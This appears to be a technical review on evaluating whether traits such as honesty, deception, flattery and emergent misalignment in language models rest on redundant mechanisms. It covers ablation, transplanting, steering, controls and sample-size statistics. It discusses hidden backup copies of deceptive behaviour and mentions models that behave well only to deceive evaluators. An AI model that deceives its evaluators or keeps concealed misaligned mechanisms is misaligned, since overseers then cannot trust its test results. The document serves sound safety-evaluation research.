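A similar greedy search found the large gaps in the 2022 map of the name-completion circuit. The map had looked nearly complete in tests that removed random groups of heads or groups of heads with the same role. The groups that the search found were hard to interpret, and most of them mixed heads with different roles.

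A greedy search can prove that a group matters jointly, but it evaluates only one removal at a time. With three equal copies, removing the first and then the second does no damage, so the search has no basis for picking either. Because it selects for damage, it can also pick components that all of the model's behaviour depends on. It tries so many groups that some will look important by chance, so the final group needs testing on new prompts.

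A search can also start with the least important heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a study of a translation model with 48 heads. The researchers repeatedly removed the least important head and rescored the rest, so a backup could gain importance once the heads it covered for were gone. They removed 79% of the heads with almost no loss of quality. This kind of pruning finds one set of heads that is enough to produce the behaviour, but it discards any spare copies. To look for those, an evaluator could remove the surviving set from the full model. If the behaviour is still there, the model has another way to produce it.

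### Transplanting a component

Transplanting moves a component's activity or weights into a model that lacks the behaviour. This tests whether the component is enough to produce the behaviour, so it can find copies that single ablations miss.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared versions of three models with and without safety training. At every token of an answer, they ran both versions on the same text and copied the activity of about 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained version into the other. This recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained version's safety score when the other version had already learned to follow instructions. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The method requires running two closely matched models at once.

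Copying a component's activity can also copy the effects of earlier components. If safety training changed only the early layers, copying the activity of late neurons could still make the other model safer, because that activity depends on the early layers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) separates an attention head's own contribution from that of earlier components by comparing the head at two points in a language model's training. Copying the later head's output into the earlier model tests whether that output is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying the head's weights instead makes it compute a new output from the earlier model's own activity, which tests what the head itself has learned.

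Transplants often recover only part of a behaviour. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at comparing images by 35 percentage points. Copying the attention patterns of selected heads into the starting model recovered 35% of that gain. In two repeats of the training, it recovered 47% and 51%. Copying the patterns of random heads recovered almost none. When the training had changed other heads, copying the selected ones recovered little.

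A failed transplant therefore doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant, because it may work only with other components that the other model lacks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes heads that are necessary for a task but don't transfer it to another prompt. The paper also warns that a small shift in probabilities isn't enough to show transfer. If the preferred answer stays the same, the transplant has affected the model but hasn't transferred the computation. A successful transplant can also mislead if the recipient was already close to producing the behaviour.

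### Does removing enough break any model?

A behaviour can disappear simply because the evaluator has removed too much of the model. When Li and colleagues projected 500 directions out of one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals fell by 27 percentage points because the model had stopped working properly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose almost twelvefold.

Removing matched random sets is the best answer to this objection. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on a different kind of bad advice. In each model, they chose five attention heads and replaced their outputs with the starting model's. They did the same with ten random sets that had as many heads in each layer as the chosen set. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

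| Bad advice about | No heads replaced | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent, so making the model incoherent would also have lowered these rates. But coherent answers became more common in all three models, rising from 118 to 132 out of 144 in the finance model. Scores on 30 maths questions changed by at most one question. The chosen heads mattered, although the test used only nine prompts and the maths check was small. The remaining misaligned answers may come from other components.

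To show redundancy, the interaction should also be measured in the random sets, because removing many heads at once might do disproportionate damage whichever heads they are. In name completion, there was almost no interaction in random groups of the same size, so the number of heads removed doesn't explain the large interaction between the name movers and their backups.

A larger drop in accuracy isn't necessarily better evidence that the removed heads are backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with eight heads chosen by the gradient-based score, and accuracy fell to 18%, though none of the eight was a known backup. When they removed the name movers with the known backups, accuracy was 71%.

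*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows what can go wrong without this control. The researchers suspected that a chest X-ray model was relying on annotations in the images. Removing one suspect head changed 5% of its predictions, and removing three changed 10%, which they took as confirmation that the model encodes the annotations redundantly. But removing the three heads changed predictions more often on normal images (11.7%) than on images with the annotations (9.8%). The result shows only that removing more heads changed more predictions, and removing any three heads might have done the same.

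Matched sets become harder to find as the group grows. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. Removing the group destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from seeing a sequence repeated, while removing 443 other heads destroyed only 2.9%. This is strong evidence against the sceptic's objection, since losing those other heads, also 43% of the total, barely affected the skill. But the group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no set that avoided the group could have the same number of heads in every layer. The closest match shared 222 heads with the group, and removing it destroyed 90.5% of the gain, so it is useless as a control.

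Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both ablations and tests of sufficiency on random sets of the same size for comparison, and measuring the effect on other behaviours. For a test of honesty, those behaviours could include answering factual questions when the model has no reason to lie. If accuracy on these questions falls as much as honesty does, the evaluator has probably damaged the model's knowledge rather than removed a source of honesty.

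### Did the copy exist before retraining?

Conditional co-ablation and iterative ablation leave the model's weights unchanged, so any copy they find was already in the model. If the behaviour is deception, that copy can take over without further training, whereas a copy that only retraining would create is a risk only if someone retrains the model.

Retraining makes it harder to tell whether a second copy already existed. If a team removes a source of deception, retrains the model and sees the deception return, training may have strengthened an existing copy or built a new one. Coalson and Hong's training method, for example, is designed to build new ways to refuse. But training can also switch on an ability the model already had, as Gröger and colleagues found with writing styles.

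The team can distinguish the two by saving the model before retraining it. After finding the components that support deception in the retrained model, they can remove the original source from the saved version and test whether the same components support deception there. If they do, the copy already existed. If they don't, the team can move the components' retrained weights into the saved version. If deception then appears, what those components learned in retraining was enough to produce it. If it doesn't, retraining may also have changed the inputs those components receive.

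## How should such an evaluation be designed?

An evaluator should first decide which quantity the conclusion will be about, because people who ask for a difference often want to know the level. This order of work avoids the most common errors:

1. State whether the question is about the level, an increment or the dependence on a component.
2. Report the absolute score in every condition, next to any differences.
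3. Check the headroom, and find harder prompts if the scores are close to the ceiling.
4. Test both removal and addition: take the component out of the full model, and put it into a model that lacks the behaviour.
5. Remove the component together with anything else that might produce the behaviour.
6. Only then interpret the differences.

If the question is about the level, the second step usually answers it.

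The fourth step matters because removing components one at a time can miss several that are each enough to flip a decision. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an addition test doesn't rule out other pathways that could produce the behaviour just as well.

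### A two-by-two example

Suppose the honesty team has also found a mechanism in the starting model that supports honest answers, perhaps by conditional co-ablation. The team can now switch the adapter on or off and leave the older mechanism intact or suppress it. These scores are invented:

| | Adapter on | Adapter off | Cost of removing the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mechanism intact | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
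| Older mechanism suppressed | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Suppressing the older mechanism costs 0.07 when the adapter is on. Removing both costs 0.72, so

$$\text{interaction} = 0.72 - 0.02 - 0.07 = 0.63$$

The level is 0.92, so the model is honest on most of these prompts. The increment is 0.02, so training barely raised the score. The model's dependence on the adapter is 0.02 while the older mechanism works, but 0.65 when that mechanism stops working. Training therefore gave the model a second source of honesty without making it noticeably more honest. A team that ran only the top row would miss this second source. Running only the bottom row might lead the team to credit the adapter with most of the model's honesty.

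If the bottom right score had been 0.83 instead of 0.20, removing the adapter would have lowered the score by 0.02 in both rows, and the interaction would have been zero. That would have meant that the adapter added very little in either row and that something else kept the model honest.

Removing the adapter raises the failure rate from 8% to 10% in the top row, a factor of 1.25, and from 15% to 80% in the bottom row, a factor of about 5. The choice of scale therefore doesn't explain this interaction.

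### Does suppression break the model?

The 0.20 might mean that the suppression damaged the model rather than removing a source of honesty. The 0.85 is some evidence against general damage, because the suppressed model still answers honestly when the adapter is on.

A harder problem is that suppression can push the model into states it never normally enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often do this. The change can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways the model doesn't otherwise use. The 0.85 might then come from a pathway that plays no part in the model's ordinary honesty.

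Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, built so that they stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then intervened on the models' activations to change their answers, and checked which successes depended on a planted pathway. The distance an intervention moved the activations from their normal values was a poor guide to this dependence. On a pronoun task, activations tended to be closer to normal, by the usual nearest-neighbour measure, in successes that relied on a planted pathway than in the others.

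A better check was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and see whether the result persisted. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges, compared with about 30% of the successes of one optimised intervention on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. These interventions changed answers instead of suppressing a mechanism, so the rates may not apply to suppression tests.

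The check could also miss real redundancy. A dormant backup does little in normal runs, so holding later neurons within their normal ranges could block a real backup as well as an artificial pathway.

Partial suppression keeps the model closer to its normal state, but it can hide redundancy. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) measured an interaction between two components of DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, of 2.01 under full ablation and 0.05 under partial suppression. If two copies can each still do the job at half strength, weakening both may change almost nothing. An interaction under partial suppression is therefore good evidence of redundancy, but finding none is only weak evidence against it. The team should also repeat the full suppression with different reference values, such as an average and the activity on another prompt, and trust the 0.20 more if the results agree.

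### Restoring headroom

In the top row, the adapter could have raised the score by at most 10 points. Harder prompts would leave more room for improvement. To test honesty, these might pressure the model to lie, for example by telling it that the truth will upset a user. If the starting model's score falls to 60% on such prompts, the adapter could raise it by up to 40 points.

It is safer to choose the kinds of prompt on one sample and score both the starting model and the modified model on another. If the evaluator simply kept the prompts that the starting model failed, the score would tend to rise on a second run even if nothing had changed, because some of those failures happened by chance. The report should also include results on ordinary prompts, because a model's honesty under pressure isn't the same as its honesty in normal use.

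A finer scoring scale may not help. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had a judge model grade answers from 1 to 7 instead of sorting them into aligned and misaligned. But 97% of the reference model's answers scored 7, so the finer scale was no better at distinguishing among the top answers.

### Scoring the answers

Logit margins avoid both the ceiling and the random variation of sampled answers, but they can measure a preference for an answer letter instead of the judgement it stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice prompts about social norms, in which each letter stood for a fixed judgement, such as "taboo" or "expected". They then reassigned the letters. In one arrangement, the vectors still raised the preference for the original letter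 by 3.0 on a log-likelihood scale and lowered the preference for the intended judgement by 0.3.

A vector that pushes the model towards "A" can also produce a false null result. If "A" is the honest answer on half of the prompts, the average effect on honesty may be zero. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that strong steering can have this effect when researchers balance the answer labels. The evaluator should report results separately for each arrangement of the labels, try weaker steering, and score written answers as well. Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores and written answers could support different conclusions about the same vector.

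Written answers cause a problem of their own when some are neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. Suppose an intervention has these effects on 100 prompts:

| | Honest | Dishonest | Neither | Honest share of clear answers | Honest share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| After | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% | 30% |

An evaluator who counts only clear answers will find no effect, even though half of the honest answers have gone, because the intervention changed which prompts counted. In Gupta and Gupta's audit of training recipes, one estimate of how much an intervention suppressed a behaviour fell from 0.162 to 0.040 because of this error. They recommend fixing the set of prompts before the intervention, dividing by the number of prompts in that set in every condition, and reporting the unclear answers separately.

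The same applies to any earlier filter. Gupta and Gupta selected questions that the model could answer from memory. If they had repeated this selection with the intervention running, the two conditions would have covered different questions.

### How many prompts does a claim of no effect need?

A small test can easily miss a difference between 90% and 92%. For two conditions with different prompts, the number needed in each is about

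$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With scores of 0.90 and 0.92, that is about 3,200 prompts per condition. With 200 per condition, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting only differences of about 8 points or more.

The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but six paraphrases of one question are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. Treating each group of related prompts as a unit when calculating the error corrects for this. Miller also recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question, because some questions are hard for both models.

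Pairing, or running each prompt in both conditions, helps a lot when the two models usually agree. If switching the adapter off makes the outcome worse on 4% of prompts and better on 2%, detecting the same 2-point difference takes about 1,200 prompts.

To show that two scores are close enough to treat as equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish this even in a large test. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and tests whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall larger than that. They can do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. An interval from −1 to 3 points supports equivalence within 5 points but not within 2.

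Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals to calculate how many prompts such tests need. The two models typically differed on 12% of items. Singh calculated that a 2-point margin requires 1,855 paired items, or 7,722 without pairing, for an 80% chance of success. Both figures are too low because they give each half of the test an 80% chance of passing, and both halves must pass. If the true difference is zero, both halves pass only about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% takes about 2,570 paired items. If the true difference is 2 points, no number of prompts can reliably certify that it is smaller than 2.

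The margin should depend on how large a difference would matter, which is partly a matter of judgement. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one, so readers can decide whether it is small enough.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel, as they do under steering. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but about 9% of answers were right only in the first version and another 9% only in the second. Reporting the number of prompts that changed in each direction would reveal the cancellation.

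### Controls

The evaluator should use several matched random interventions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. In Gupta and Gupta's audit, removing a chosen group of late components reduced a measure of the behaviour by 0.174, while removing each of 100 random groups reduced it by 0.141 on average. About a third of the random groups reduced it at least as much as the chosen group did.

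Random directions of the same length can still be too weak a comparison, because they may disturb the model less than the steering vector does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also compared the vector with directions chosen to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The vector still had a much larger effect on the target behaviour, so general disruption couldn't explain that effect.

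The evaluator should also check unrelated abilities, such as answering factual questions, and test the scoring method on damaged models. One of the auditors labelled 20 answers written under an intervention. A judge model's labels matched the auditor's in 95% of cases, but those from word matching did so in only 75%.

A negative result from a redundancy test means little unless the test can detect redundancy that is known to exist. One positive control is GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, where a working procedure should find the large interaction that Gong and colleagues measured. Another is the set of refusal models that Coalson and Hong trained to fail closed, since refusal is closer to a value than name completion is. An evaluator could also build a control by training two adapters, each of which makes the same model honest by itself, and running them together. If the adapters still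 work when combined, removing either one should change the honesty score little, and removing both should return it to its original level.

### Three purposes

To credit a training method with an effect, the evaluator needs to compare the model with one trained the same way on data without the feature being studied. Kaplan found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. An evaluator studying harmful advice who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original would have blamed the harmful content for some of that drop.

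When developers combine methods, redundancy can make the second one applied seem useless. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) deals with this by testing training changes in combination. Five changes have 32 possible combinations, so the researchers ran a balanced selection of 16, each twice. This takes half as many runs as testing every combination twice, but some effects can't be distinguished from one another.

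To certify that a trait is gone, the evaluator needs to find little of it in every condition that might reveal it. Suppose a developer has trained an adapter to stop a model from flattering users. The evaluator can test the model with and without its usual system prompt, under pressure to flatter, and with other known safeguards suppressed. If users or attackers could switch the adapter off, the evaluator must test that too. The certificate should also give an upper limit on the trait's rate. If none of 1,000 independent answers contains flattery, the 95% upper limit on the true rate for such prompts is still about 0.3%.

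Steering towards the trait is harder to interpret, because strong enough steering might make any model flatter its users. The evaluator should apply the same steering to a model that never had the trait. If the model from which the trait was supposedly removed starts flattering users at a much lower steering strength, some of the old mechanism may remain.

To judge robustness, the evaluator needs to know how the behavior depends on each component and on combinations of them. In the two-by-two example, the model scores at least 0.85 after losing either component but only 0.20 after losing both. Whether that is acceptable depends on what could go wrong. An operator might leave the adapter off by mistake but is unlikely to suppress the older mechanism by accident. Someone who has the weights and wants a dishonest model could do both.

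### Testing without access to the weights

An outsider can't ablate a component, but can often change a setting that affects the same behaviour. Kaplan's study includes a two-by-two test of this kind. It compared two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one fine-tuned on correct medical advice and the other on advice that was 75% harmful. The score is the share of answers in which the model declined resources or powers its task didn't need.

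| | Correct advice | 75% harmful advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 97% | 95% | −1.2 points |
| Reasoning off | 88% | 57% | −30.4 points |

An equivalence test would have placed the two models within 3 points of each other with reasoning on, but the effect of the harmful training was obvious once reasoning was off. The ceiling explains only part of this contrast, since the gap also grows from about 0.3 to 1.7 on the logit scale when reasoning is off. Kaplan had the weights, but anyone who can query both versions and turn reasoning off can run the same comparison. A system prompt can also serve as the second switch if the service lets users change it.

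Outsiders can also search for differences they didn't expect. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model summarise how the answers differed. The method found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. It missed another model's hidden assumption that its user was female, because the answers never stated it explicitly.

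When a test requires the weights, an outsider can ask the developer for the starting model's score, the raw score in every condition, and the results of a joint ablation. Providing the first two takes almost no work if the developer has already published a difference between scores.

### Isn't a behavioural score enough?

If the question is how often a model answers honestly in ordinary use, a good sample of ordinary prompts is better evidence than any ablation. The objection that none of this is necessary, because what matters is what the model does, is therefore largely right when the aim is to measure the level of a behavior. Ablation and steering tests also subtract one score from another, so they are only as trustworthy as those scores.

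But a score applies only to the conditions the evaluator tested. Kaplan's two models looked the same until the reasoning was turned off. More behavioural tests can find such cases if the evaluator tries the right setting, but an untested setting can still expose a failure later. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are also weak against a model that behaves well only to deceive its evaluators.

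A single score also can't show how many mechanisms would have to fail before the behaviour did. A second model could also score 0.92 but have no older mechanism, so all of its honesty above 0.20 would come from the adapter. Switching off the adapter would then lower its score to 0.20, compared with 0.90 for the first model.
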